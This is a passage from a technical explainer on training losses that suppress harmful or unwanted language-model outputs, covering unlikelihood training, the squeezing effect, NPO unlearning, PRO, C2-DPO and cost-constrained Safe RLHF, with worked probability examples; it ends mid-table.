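On-policy samples rarely contain the harmful response D. If developers already know that D is harmful, they can add a term to the loss that lowers D's probability directly, without waiting for the model to produce it. This requires neither a reward model nor a better response to compare with D.

### Unlikelihood training

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. A model that always picks the most likely next token easily gets stuck in repetition. In one of the paper's examples, a list of the languages in a song ends with the word "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. About 43% of the short word sequences in continuations generated this way were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

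Their token-level loss has two terms at each position of the training text:

−log p(x_t) − α Σ_{c in C} log(1 − p(c))

The first term is the ordinary loss for the correct next token x_t. The second, weighted by α, penalizes the probability of every token in C, the set of unwanted tokens. Welleck and colleagues used all the tokens that had already appeared in the text, except x_t, as C, so nobody had to label anything.

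This version applies the penalty only within human-written text, but the worst repetition occurs in text the model writes. The sequence-level version therefore has the model continue a passage by 100 words. A program marks every word that belongs to a repeated sequence, and training applies −log(1 − p) to the marked words. The researchers fine-tuned with this loss for just 1,500 updates, mixing it equally with the original loss. They measured the share of repeated four-word sequences in text generated by picking the most likely word each time and in text generated by beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

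| Training | Repeats, most likely word | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

Human text scored 0.6%. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both losses to the ordinary one in 82% of comparisons. The models were much smaller than today's, and the experiment tested repetition, not harm. But it showed that models with almost the same perplexity can write very differently, so the ordinary loss leaves a lot undetermined too.

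Developers can combine unlikelihood with on-policy sampling, because unlikelihood is a loss and on-policy sampling is a way of finding examples. Sequence-level unlikelihood already does this by taking its bad examples from the model's own continuations.

### How hard each loss pushes

A simpler way to suppress a bad output is to minimize log p, the logarithm of its probability. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it reverses ordinary training, which minimizes −log p. Gradient ascent behaves very differently from the unlikelihood loss once the output becomes rare.

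Let b be the bad output and j any other. By the softmax formula, log p_b rises at the rate 1 − p_b when b's own logit rises, and falls at the rate p_j when the logit of j rises. A step of size η that minimizes log p_b therefore changes the logits by

Δz_b = −η (1 − p_b)  and  Δz_j = +η p_j

For the unlikelihood loss, the chain rule multiplies both changes by p_b/(1 − p_b), which gives

Δz_b = −η p_b  and  Δz_j = +η p_b p_j/(1 − p_b)

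The two losses push in the same direction and differ only in strength. As p_b approaches zero, the first loss still pushes b's logit down with a force close to 1, while the force of the unlikelihood loss also approaches zero.

These are the results of a single step of size 1 in the four-response example, if each response has its own logit:

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4999 | 0.0001 |
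| Minimize log p of B | 0.307 | 0.068 | 0.625 | 0.000076 |
| Unlikelihood loss on B | 0.307 | 0.155 | 0.538 | 0.000095 |
| Minimize log p of D | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.559 | 0.000025 |
| Unlikelihood loss on D | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.4999 | 0.00009999 |
| Minimize log p of C | 0.425 | 0.256 | 0.318 | 0.000105 |

When training pushes B down, C gains most of the probability that B loses, and D also becomes rarer. In the first section, lowering only B's logit raised D's probability to 0.000114. A gradient step has a different effect because it also raises the other logits, each in proportion to its response's probability. In the second row of the table, the step makes the softmax denominator 1.319 times as large, so a response gains probability only if its logit rises by more than log 1.319, or 0.277. C's logit rises by 0.4999 and A's by 0.3, but D's rises by only 0.0001.

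The unlikelihood loss has the opposite weakness. It barely changes D, whose probability would take about 7,200 steps to halve. In practice, developers apply the loss to each token, and a rare response can consist of fairly common tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.4 each make a response with a probability of about 0.0001, and the loss pushes on each token with a force of 0.4. Harmless responses that begin with the same tokens also lose probability.

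### The squeezing effect

Minimizing log p of D removes only 0.000075 of probability from D, but C gains 0.059, nearly 800 times as much. Almost all of that gain comes from A and B, one of which is the response that labelers prefer. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple classifier that a negative update always lowers the probability of its target and raises the probability of the most likely other output. The remaining outputs tend to lose probability if they were already unlikely. The effect is stronger when the distribution is concentrated on a few outputs and when the target is rare before the update.

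Training can also shrink an output's probability by enlarging the denominator of the softmax, and raising the largest logit does this fastest. But if the target is the most common response, as in the last row of the table, all the other responses gain probability. A model mostly samples responses that are already likely, which is one reason why bad examples sampled on-policy do less damage than those from a fixed dataset. This also fits Peng and colleagues' finding that training only on incorrect samples slowed the concentration of probability.

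*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version for a single update with independent logits. A stronger penalty lowers the target's probability further, and the probabilities of the remaining outputs never become more even relative to each other.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real training. They took 5,000 preference pairs from each of two common datasets and trained six open models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of many other responses, such as paraphrases, answers to different questions and random strings of words. During DPO, every response they tracked lost probability, even the preferred one, a case of likelihood displacement.

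To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The average log-probability of the resulting text rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the average for the preferred responses from −130 to −90. The resulting text may not be a sensible response, or even grammatical, so the measurement shows that the model's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated but doesn't identify a complete response that gained the probability that others lost.

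In the four-response example, the two halves of a DPO step have opposite effects on the logits of C and D, and these effects cancel out. But in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) argues that they don't cancel in long responses. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the two updates act on the same next-token distribution only for the first two words. After that, the preceding text differs, so nothing offsets the negative update. Ren tested this idea on random sequences from a vocabulary of 16 tokens. The predicted distributions became flatter with positive updates alone and more concentrated with positive and negative updates of equal strength.

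Since squeezing is worst when the dispreferred response is already rare, Ren and Sutherland tried making it more common first. They ran supervised fine-tuning on both responses of each pair, then DPO as usual. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against one trained in the ordinary way before DPO, and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 60% after the same four passes. If the dispreferred responses are harmful, however, the first stage trains the model to produce them. Ren acknowledges this risk and suggests fine-tuning on a variety of acceptable responses instead.

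Other researchers report squeezing in different kinds of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process images and text, and attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", bad responses that already have a low probability but still produce large gradients. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, attribute the limited range of problems that models learn to solve through reinforcement learning to squeezing. They alternate GRPO with training on the model's own earlier samples, which spreads probability out again. In one mathematics contest, this raised the share of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved within 128 attempts by ten percentage points, to 63.3%. The gain is consistent with their explanation, but any method that restores variety might produce it.

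Yeo and colleagues instead vary the penalty from token to token. When they restarted failed solutions by Qwen3-4B-Base at points where the model had been confident, 7.0% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with 16.3% when they restarted at uncertain points. Their method therefore penalizes confident tokens in failed solutions more and uncertain ones less. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the trained model solved 53.3% of the problems within 32 attempts, compared with 33.3% with GRPO. The method also changes how strongly training rewards tokens in correct solutions, so the penalties account for only part of the improvement.

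All the calculations in the table assume that the logits are independent, but in a real network they are not. If D resembles C in wording, the update that raises C's logit will also raise D's. In the step that minimizes log p of B, an extra rise of 0.28 in D's logit would cancel the fall in D's probability, and an extra rise of 0.5 would bring that probability to 0.000125. The squeezing effect therefore does not guarantee that rare harmful responses become rarer.

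### Negative preference optimization

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data, such as private information or copyrighted books. Many methods minimize log p on the text to forget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this soon destroys the model's general abilities and makes it write gibberish. They attribute the damage to the constant downward push on log p, which keeps changing the weights long after the model has forgotten the text.

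Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, is the DPO loss without the preferred response. With t for the bad response's probability divided by its reference probability, the loss is

(2/β) log(1 + t^β)

The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of log p multiplied by a weight, 2t^β/(1 + t^β), where t is the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The weight is 1 when training starts and shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) likewise describes NPO as a stabilized form of gradient ascent.

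The next table compares the strength of each loss with that of minimizing log p:

| Loss | At the start | At a tenth of the starting probability | At a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize log p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood on B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Unlikelihood on D | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The unlikelihood loss weakens when an output is rare in absolute terms, while NPO weakens when the output is rare compared with the reference model. NPO can therefore push D well below 0.0001. But its first step is the same as when minimizing log p, so it initially moves just as much probability from A and B to C. A small β makes the weight shrink very slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

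Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. They also tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictional authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the biographies, tried to make it forget some of them, and used a statistical test to compare its outputs with those of a model that had never seen the ones to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining biographies passed the test while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With careful tuning, the combination also worked for 50% and 90%.

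The additional training on the remaining data protected those abilities, and giving it more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently and in the usual style, but with wrong facts. These wrong answers are unlabeled responses that gained probability because the correct ones lost it. They count as a success in unlearning because a model without the biographies would produce them, but fluent wrong answers from a medical assistant would be a new harm.

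### Why learning from bad examples alone needs a KL term

NPO weakens the push as the bad output becomes rarer. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, start from the model they want and derive a loss with a different safeguard. The ideal model in their derivation is the reference model with its bad responses removed:

q(y) = π_ref(y) (1 − bad(y)) / Z

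Here bad(y) is the probability that response y is bad, and Z makes the total equal to 1. To imitate this model, π should maximize the sum of q(y) log π(y) over all responses. Multiplying by Z and separating the two parts of the bracket gives

Σ_y π_ref(y) log π(y) − Σ_y π_ref(y) bad(y) log π(y)

The first sum equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. The second is the average log-probability of the bad responses, times the share f of the reference model's responses that are bad. Dividing everything by f leaves

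−E_bad[log π(y)] − (1/f) KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term lowers the probability of the bad responses, and the KL term is meant to leave the good ones as they were. If the data consisted of good examples instead, maximizing their log-probability would be enough, because good examples specify where the probability should go, while bad examples specify only which responses should lose it.

In the four-response example with B as the bad response, f is 0.2 and the KL term has a weight of 5. The optimum gives B a probability of zero and multiplies the other probabilities by 1.25, so A has 0.375, C has 0.625 and D has 0.000125. The unlabeled responses keep their proportions, unlike in a squeezing step. With a weight of 10, the optimum would give B a probability of 0.111. With any weight below 5 there is no optimum, because the objective improves without limit as B's probability approaches zero.

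In practice, developers replace 1/f with a fixed number β, which can be far too low for a rare output. If the bad response is D, f is 0.0001, so the exact weight 1/f would be 10,000. The term is also a forward KL divergence, so it does little to stop other rare responses from becoming more likely.

The experiments mostly confirm the derivation. In simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid figure walk, the researchers marked the two best of four sampled actions as good and the other two as bad, so f was one half and the exact weight was 2. When training used only the bad actions, performance depended heavily on β, which had to be above 1, and without the KL term the model could quickly collapse. When training used only the good actions, β made hardly any difference. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on responses to 500,000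 prompts. The model could learn from rejected responses alone if β was high enough, but it learned faster from accepted and rejected responses together.

In one robot experiment, penalizing bad actions helped far more than giving extra weight to good ones. The robot had to stack objects, and the data contained many failed attempts. Imitating all the data earned an average reward of 24, and adding extra weight on good actions raised it to 26. Imitation with a penalty on bad actions earned 77, and combining all three earned 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they constructed the dataset to make this effect strong.

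They also note as a limitation that the method needs a good estimate of the KL divergence. For language models, they calculate it exactly over the whole vocabulary at each token. Where an exact calculation is impossible, the method needs many samples from the reference model.

### Known harms and their rewordings

Naming bad outputs makes the most sense when developers can specify the harm exactly, as with a person's social security number or a passage from a novel. The loss then acts on that output even if the model would rarely produce it. Log p, the unlikelihood loss and the NPO loss fall only when the bad output's probability falls, whereas DPO's loss can fall even while the dispreferred response becomes more likely, as long as the preferred response's probability grows by a larger factor. No reward model has to score the bad output, so a wrong score cannot turn the penalty into a reward.

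The main objection is that the loss contains no information about harms nobody has named. The unlikelihood loss on B is 0.105 whenever B's probability is 0.1, whether D's probability is 0.0001 or 0.4. Adding a KL term generally limits changes in D's probability, but it penalizes any departure from the reference model, harmful or not.

Rewordings make this worse, because the same harmful content can be phrased in a huge number of ways. Suppose a dangerous instruction has about a million equally likely wordings and developers name a thousand of them. Even if training lowers the probability of all thousand to zero, it directly removes only 0.1% of the instruction's total probability. How much the probability of the other wordings changes depends on how far the update carries over to them through the shared weights.

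Ren and Sutherland's experiments offer some evidence that penalizing a response also lowers the probability of similar ones. During DPO, paraphrases of dispreferred responses lost probability even though none of them appeared in training, but they lost it more slowly than the originals. Nearly every response was losing probability, but paraphrases of preferred responses fell more slowly than paraphrases of dispreferred ones, so part of the penalty carries over to responses with similar wording or meaning. However, these were ordinary chat responses, and a partial fall may not be enough for a dangerous instruction.

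The unlearning results also leave the question open. Zhang and colleagues defer testing with adversarial prompts, which people design to draw out forbidden content, to future work. They note that other researchers had already developed attacks that extract data from unlearned models. A model can pass the TOFU test and still reveal the forgotten facts when asked in an unexpected way.

Developers can cover more rewordings by naming a type of output instead of listing specific outputs. Welleck and colleagues did this with repetition, since a simple program can find repeated words in any text, including new samples from the model. No simple program can recognize harmful advice in every wording, so developers would need a trained classifier to mark the samples. Training could then penalize a rewording only if the model sampled it and the classifier recognized it.

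## Constraining all unlabeled responses as one total

Developers cannot list every harmful wording in advance, but they can always calculate the total probability of the unlabeled responses to a prompt. Guo and colleagues built this total into a preference loss in their method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO). The method came out of an analysis of why the DPO loss leaves the unlabeled responses undetermined.

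### Splitting the DPO loss

Let d be β times the amount by which the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the dispreferred one's. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(d), and a little algebra turns it into a sum:

−log σ(d) = log 2 − d/2 + KL(½ ‖ σ(d))

The last term is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(d). When d = 1, the three terms are 0.693, −0.5 and 0.120, which add up to 0.313.

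Guo and colleagues call −d/2 the optimizer and the KL term the regularizer. The optimizer falls without limit as the preferred response gains probability and the dispreferred one loses it. The regularizer is lowest when the two log-ratios are equal, and it has the same value for d and −d, so it doesn't depend on which response people preferred.

With more than two responses, the optimizer becomes

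−β E[s(y) log π(y|x)]

where the score s(y) is the chance that people prefer y to another response from the same source, minus one half. The regularizer becomes half the average KL term over all pairs. Because the optimizer needs only one score per response, the same loss can also use ratings or accept/reject marks.

The regularizer needs no labels, so developers could apply it to any response, including C and D. Standard DPO applies it only to labeled pairs, which Guo and colleagues identify as the source of the underdetermination. Halving the probabilities of both A and B doesn't change d, so the regularizer doesn't change. The optimizer also stays the same, because A and B have opposite scores.

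A regularizer over all pairs would increase if D gained probability and C did not. Suppose the probabilities of A and B halve and D gains the freed 0.25. D's log-ratio is then 7.8 and C's is still zero. With β = 1, the KL term for the pair of C and D is about 3.2, up from zero before training.

### The same ratio for every unlabeled response

Let μ(y) be the weight of response y in the full regularizer, with a positive weight for every possible response, and write r(y) for β times the log-ratio of y. Guo and colleagues proved that if the loss has a minimum, every unlabeled response y satisfies

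Σ_y' μ(y') σ(r(y) − r(y')) = ½

at that minimum. The left side grows with r(y), so only one value of r(y) can solve the equation, and it is the same for all unlabeled responses. Each of them therefore ends at the same multiple k of its reference probability. Labeled responses with a positive score end above k times their reference probability, and those with a negative score end below it.

In the four-response example, C therefore stays 4,999 times as likely as D, which is sensible for a loss that has no information about either. RLHF gives the same result when C and D have equal rewards. The value of k is whatever makes all probabilities sum to 1. When k exceeds 1, as it can, the probabilities of harmful and harmless unlabeled responses grow by the same factor.

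This result holds only at the exact minimum. During training, the regularizer pushes on the log-probability of y with a force proportional to μ(y). The average μ(y) over 10^60 sensible responses is less than 10^-60, so even a full regularizer would hardly push back against any single response.

The loss has a minimum only if the regularizer is strong enough. As B's probability approaches zero, the optimizer falls without limit while the regularizer rises without limit, and the coefficient α in front of the regularizer decides which one wins. For preference pairs, Guo and colleagues proved that

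α ≥ 1/η²

is enough, where η is the share of the weight μ that belongs to labeled responses. They use η = 2/3, so α must be at least 2.25.

When α equals 1/η², PRO is the DPO loss on a larger set of comparisons. The labeled pairs keep their labels, and every comparison that involves an unlabeled response counts as a tie, as if people had preferred each side half the time. The minimum exists because of these ties. With only the labeled pairs, making B rarer always lowers the DPO loss, but if B has also tied with other responses, the loss is infinite for a model that never gives B.

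### The hyper response

Nobody can compute a regularizer over 10^1000 responses. Developers could sample a few of them, but Guo and colleagues estimate that generating text takes 10 to 100 times as long as training on it, and the responses outside the sample would again be unconstrained. They therefore merge all unlabeled responses into one item, the hyper response H, whose log-ratio is

log [(1 − π(y_w|x) − π(y_l|x)) / (1 − π_ref(y_w|x) − π_ref(y_l|x))]

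This takes almost no extra computation, because DPO already calculates all four probabilities. Up to a constant factor, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(r_w − r_l) + T(r_w − r_H) + T(r_l − r_H)

where r_w, r_l and r_H are β times the three log-ratios, and T(d) = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) is the loss for a tie. It thus gives equal weight to three comparisons: the labeled preference, a tie between the preferred response and H, and a tie between the dispreferred response and H.

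In the four-response example with β = 1, this loss starts at 3 log 2, or 2.079. Unlike the DPO loss, it rises when A and B halve, to 2.367. The minimum has k = 0.811:

| Response | Reference model | Minimum with the full regularizer | Minimum with the hyper response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.3 | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| B (dispreferred) | 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| C (unlabeled) | 0.4999 | 0.405 | any share of 0.4055 |
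| D (unlabeled, harmful) | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | the rest of the 0.4055 |

Guo and colleagues proved in general that merging the unlabeled responses into H changes neither the probabilities of the labeled responses at the minimum of the loss nor the total for the unlabeled ones. But the loss then no longer controls how that total is divided. If D's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.2501 and C's falls by the same amount, H still has 0.5 and the PRO loss is still 2.079, although the KL divergence from the reference model is 1.78 nats.

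Guo and colleagues acknowledge this loss of control but consider it much less serious than DPO's underdetermination. They argue that a fixed total prevents any single response's probability from growing indefinitely. They add that nearly all unlabeled responses start with extremely low probabilities, so the model would seldom produce them even after a moderate increase.

The cap holds but is loose, and in the example it would let D reach 0.4055. The argument about low starting probabilities assumes that increases stay moderate, which the loss does not ensure. Even moderate increases can add up when a harmful answer has many wordings. If a million wordings each have a probability of 10^-10, their total probability is 0.0001. If each becomes a thousand times as likely, each is still very rare at 10^-7, but the total rises to 0.1.

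The method does let developers leave a response out of H. If they know about D, they can give it its own term in the regularizer, and at the minimum D then keeps the ratio k like any other unlabeled response outside H. As in the previous section, this requires naming D, but the term is meant to preserve D's share among the unlabeled responses, whereas the unlikelihood loss is meant to remove D.

### Why the total can hardly move

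Unlike A and B, real labeled responses have probabilities near zero. If a response has 200 tokens, each with probability 1/e (about 0.37), its probability is e^-200, roughly 10^-87. Two such responses leave H with a probability of about 1 − 2 × 10^-87. Even if training makes both 10^20 times as likely, H's probability falls by only about 10^-67. Standard 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, would round H's probability to exactly 1 before and after training.

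When responses are long, a cap on the total therefore barely limits any single unlabeled response, whose probability could still grow to almost 1. The cap matters only for prompts with very short answers, such as "yes" or "no", where the labeled responses can have a large share of the probability.

An appendix by Guo and colleagues on implementation confirms this. It describes H's probability as "extremely close to one" under both models, and in all the experiments they report, the researchers simply set the log-ratio of H to zero. The loss they trained with was therefore

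−log σ(r_w − r_l) + T(r_w) + T(r_l)

in which only the labeled responses appear. The two ties now pull each labeled response towards its own reference probability. This does fix something that DPO leaves open, because lowering both responses by the same factor raises the loss. At the minimum, r_w is 0.756 and r_l is −0.756. With β = 0.1, the preferred response becomes about 1,900 times as likely as under the reference model and the dispreferred one 1,900 times less likely. For responses that start at 10^-87, the unlabeled responses would still have practically all the probability.

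With β = 0.003, which Guo and colleagues used in some experiments, the preferred response would have to become e^252 times as likely. A response that starts with probability e^-200 cannot rise that far, so training would stop well before the minimum or reach a point where H is no longer close to 1.

### How PRO performed

The experiments therefore test how well it works to tie the labeled responses to their reference probabilities. Guo and colleagues compared PRO with DPO and two methods for other kinds of feedback: Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from accept/reject marks, and noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which learns from numerical ratings.

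The first experiment trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek-V3 judged the models' responses against the preferred responses in the dataset. With β = 0.1, DPO's responses became much longer during training and its win rate fell substantially. KTO's average response length grew from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell by 6.64%. PRO kept both length and win rate close to their values at the first evaluation, whether it was trained on pairs or on accept/reject marks. The judge's instructions asked for concise answers as well as helpful and harmless ones, so the longer responses probably lowered the win rates directly.

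In the next experiment, they trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 instructions with four rated responses each. AlpacaEval 2 compares answers with those of a strong model and here corrects for length, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and ARC consists of science questions. Each entry is a method's best result over several values of β:

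| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.69% | 4.87 | 2.40% | 51.54% |
| DPO | 18.36% | 5.52 | 19.22% | 61.77% |
| KTO | 17.39% | 5.98 | 25.69% | 55.38% |
| NCA | 17.21% | 6.03 | 26.43% | 58.62% |
| PRO, preference pairs | 20.21% | 6.06 | 29.02% | 61.26% |
| PRO, accept/reject marks | 20.46% | 6.06 | 30.13% | 59.81% |

PRO matched or beat the best alternative on most tests, and the gap to DPO was largest on IFEval. Under DPO, the log-ratios of the preferred responses rose at first and then fell continuously, while under PRO they stayed positive throughout. Tying the labeled responses to the reference model prevented likelihood displacement in this run.

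The most demanding test used very unbalanced feedback. Guo and colleagues split the Anthropic-HH pairs into accepted and rejected responses and discarded 99% of the accepted ones. To compensate, they gave the remaining accepted responses more weight. At its usual setting, α = 2.5, PRO won only 5.57% of comparisons and often repeated meaningless tokens. KTO won 22.56%. Increasing β tenfold or a hundredfold did not help, but increasing α did:

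| α | Win rate with 1% of accepted responses |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.57% |
| 10 | 35.24% |
| 17.5 | 57.21% |
| 25 | 52.02% |

The best of these results exceeds the 53.37% that PRO reached with the full dataset. Guo and colleagues explain the different effects of α and β by the shape of the regularizer, whose pull on a response levels off once the log-ratios are far apart. A larger β makes the pull reach its maximum sooner, but only α raises this maximum relative to the push from the labels. Abdolmaleki and colleagues similarly found that training on bad examples alone works only with a strong tie to the reference model.

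When the researchers instead discarded 99% of the rejected responses, PRO already reached 48.87% and KTO 48.33% with the usual settings. A shortage of good examples therefore did much more harm than a shortage of bad ones.

No experiment measured harmful unlabeled outputs. The judge's instructions for Anthropic-HH included harmlessness as one of three criteria, but the judge gave only a single overall verdict. A model could score well on all of these tests even if a response like D had become a hundred times as likely.

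### C2-DPO and the labeled pair's total

Asadi and colleagues limit displacement with a constraint on the pair itself. Their method, C2-DPO, keeps the DPO loss and asks that

φ(π(y_w|x)) + φ(π(y_l|x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w|x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l|x))

for some function φ that always increases. The right side is constant during training, so one response can rise only if the other falls. Together with a DPO solution that favors the preferred response, this guarantees that the preferred response ends above its reference probability and the dispreferred one below it.

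They tried two choices of φ. With φ(p) = p, the pair keeps its total probability, so the unlabeled responses keep theirs as well. With φ(p) = log p, the pair keeps the product of its probabilities, and the total can change. In the four-response example, suppose A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 1:

| Constraint | A | B | C and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant total | 0.402 | 0.098 | 0.500 |
| Constant product | 0.495 | 0.121 | 0.384 |

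If the total probability of the unlabeled responses stays constant, the preferred response can gain at most the probability the dispreferred one had. A can therefore gain at most 0.2, which limits how much training can concentrate probability on one answer. Neither constraint affects how the remaining probability is divided between C and D.

In practice, C2-DPO adds a penalty for violating the constraint, with a weight λ of 0.0002, so training encourages the constraint but doesn't guarantee it. When the constraint keeps the pair's total constant, the penalty is λ times the squared change in the logarithm of that total. Using the pair's total avoids the problem that makes PRO's total uninformative. If the log-probabilities of two long responses both fall by 50, the pair's total shrinks by a factor of e^50 and the penalty is 0.0002 × 50² = 0.5, about the size of the DPO loss. The logarithm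 of the unlabeled total would hardly change, because the two totals sum to 1 and the pair's total is tiny.

Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and had Claude Sonnet 3.5 compare answers to 200 prompts. All four versions of C2-DPO, with either φ and either a squared or an absolute penalty, beat DPO on average over ten runs. The constant-product constraint, which does not keep the unlabeled total fixed, produced the best answers, and it also beat DPO on the larger Olmo-13B. Claude was asked to pick the more helpful answer, so the comparison gives no evidence about rare harms. Asadi and colleagues say they have no clear picture of which unseen responses gain probability.

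### Totals defined by content

PRO and C2-DPO group responses by whether they have a label. Grouping them by content would be more useful for safety, because moving probability from C to D changes the total for harmful responses but not the total for unlabeled ones.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) developed this idea in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. Developers choose features of a text that a program or classifier can detect, and specify how common each should be. For example, they might require half of all generated biographies to be about women. Among all distributions that meet the requirements, the method aims for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model:

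π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Σ_i λ_i φ_i(y)) / Z

Here φ_i(y) is the value of feature i for text y, the numbers λ_i are chosen so that each feature's average equals its required value, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This distribution is the RLHF optimum for a reward built from the features. Training then fits an ordinary language model to it.

Suppose the only feature is whether a response is harmful, and developers require harmful responses to have a total probability of 0.00001. In the target, the probability of D falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001, and those of A, B and C each grow by 0.009%. Responses with the same features keep their original proportions, because any other split would increase the KL divergence. The target therefore determines how probability is split among individual responses, which the hyper response leaves open. If the classifier misses D, D just keeps its small share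 among the responses classified as harmless. However, the trained model only approximates the target, and a rare response's probability can be far from its target value without affecting the fit much.

### Limits on average cost

The best-known safety constraint of this kind is an upper limit on average harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. They also trained the cost model on labels marking each response as safe or unsafe, so that its score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

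Their original goal was to maximize the average reward while every response the model might give has a cost of zero or less. This would have ruled out D altogether. They gave it up because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible responses, and replaced it with a limit on the average:

E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where c is the cost and the number d sets how strict the limit is. Training maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts λ as it goes. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and when the model meets the limit, λ shrinks.

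This worked well for common harms. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of training, adding prompts from attacks on the model after the first round. On test prompts that included many chosen to provoke harm, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. Training with a fixed weight on cost did worse at all seven weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

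A limit on the average cost, however, lets low-cost responses offset a harmful one. Suppose the harmless responses A, B and C each have a cost of −1 and the severely harmful response D has a cost of 100. With d = 0, the limit allows D to reach a probability of 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is 99 times its starting value. If training also lowers the cost of each harmless response to −2, D can rise to 0.0196. As long as the average stays below the limit, λ shrinks towards zero and D's cost has less influence on training. D's probability then grows if the reward model favors it, and only the KL penalty limits that growth.

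*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that change other parts of the procedure. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the cost limit with high statistical confidence, and SafeDPO trains directly on preference data, as DPO does. High confidence protects against errors in measuring the average, but D can still grow even when the average is measured accurately.

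### Limits on the tail

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with constraints on the whole distribution of costs. One common measure of the worst outcomes is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which at the 99% level is the average cost of the worst 1% of responses. With the same costs as before, it rises steeply as D becomes more common:

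| Probability of D | Average cost | 99th percentile of cost | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.99 | −1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | −0.90 | −1 | 9.1 |
| 0.0099 | −0.0001 | −1 | 99.0 |

The average stays below zero in every row. The 99th percentile doesn't change, because D always makes up less than 1% of responses. A limit of 1 on the average of the worst 1% would rule out the last two rows.

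First-order stochastic dominance is an even stricter condition. It requires that, for every cost level, the trained model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed it. Any increase in D would violate this. Exact dominance is hard to train for, so the method, RAD, uses a softer version. It sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, measures how much lower the trained model's cost is at each position, and requires the weighted sum of these improvements to reach a threshold κ. Positions where the trained model's cost is higher count as zero.

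This softer condition reopens the gap when all positions have equal weight. For example, with κ = 10, the value used in the experiments, a model passes if the cost of ordinary responses falls from −1 to −12 while D rises to 0.0099, because the improvements sum to about 10.9. It would also pass a limit of −10 on the average cost. If only the worst 1% of positions count, the sum is 0.11 and the model fails. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantees hold only if the positions with higher cost disappear, which they say typically happens as training converges.

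They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings on BeaverTails, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The cost model measured the share of safe responses. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training, GPT-4o-mini compared the responses with those of a model trained by Safe RLHF, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Training | Safe responses | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
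|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
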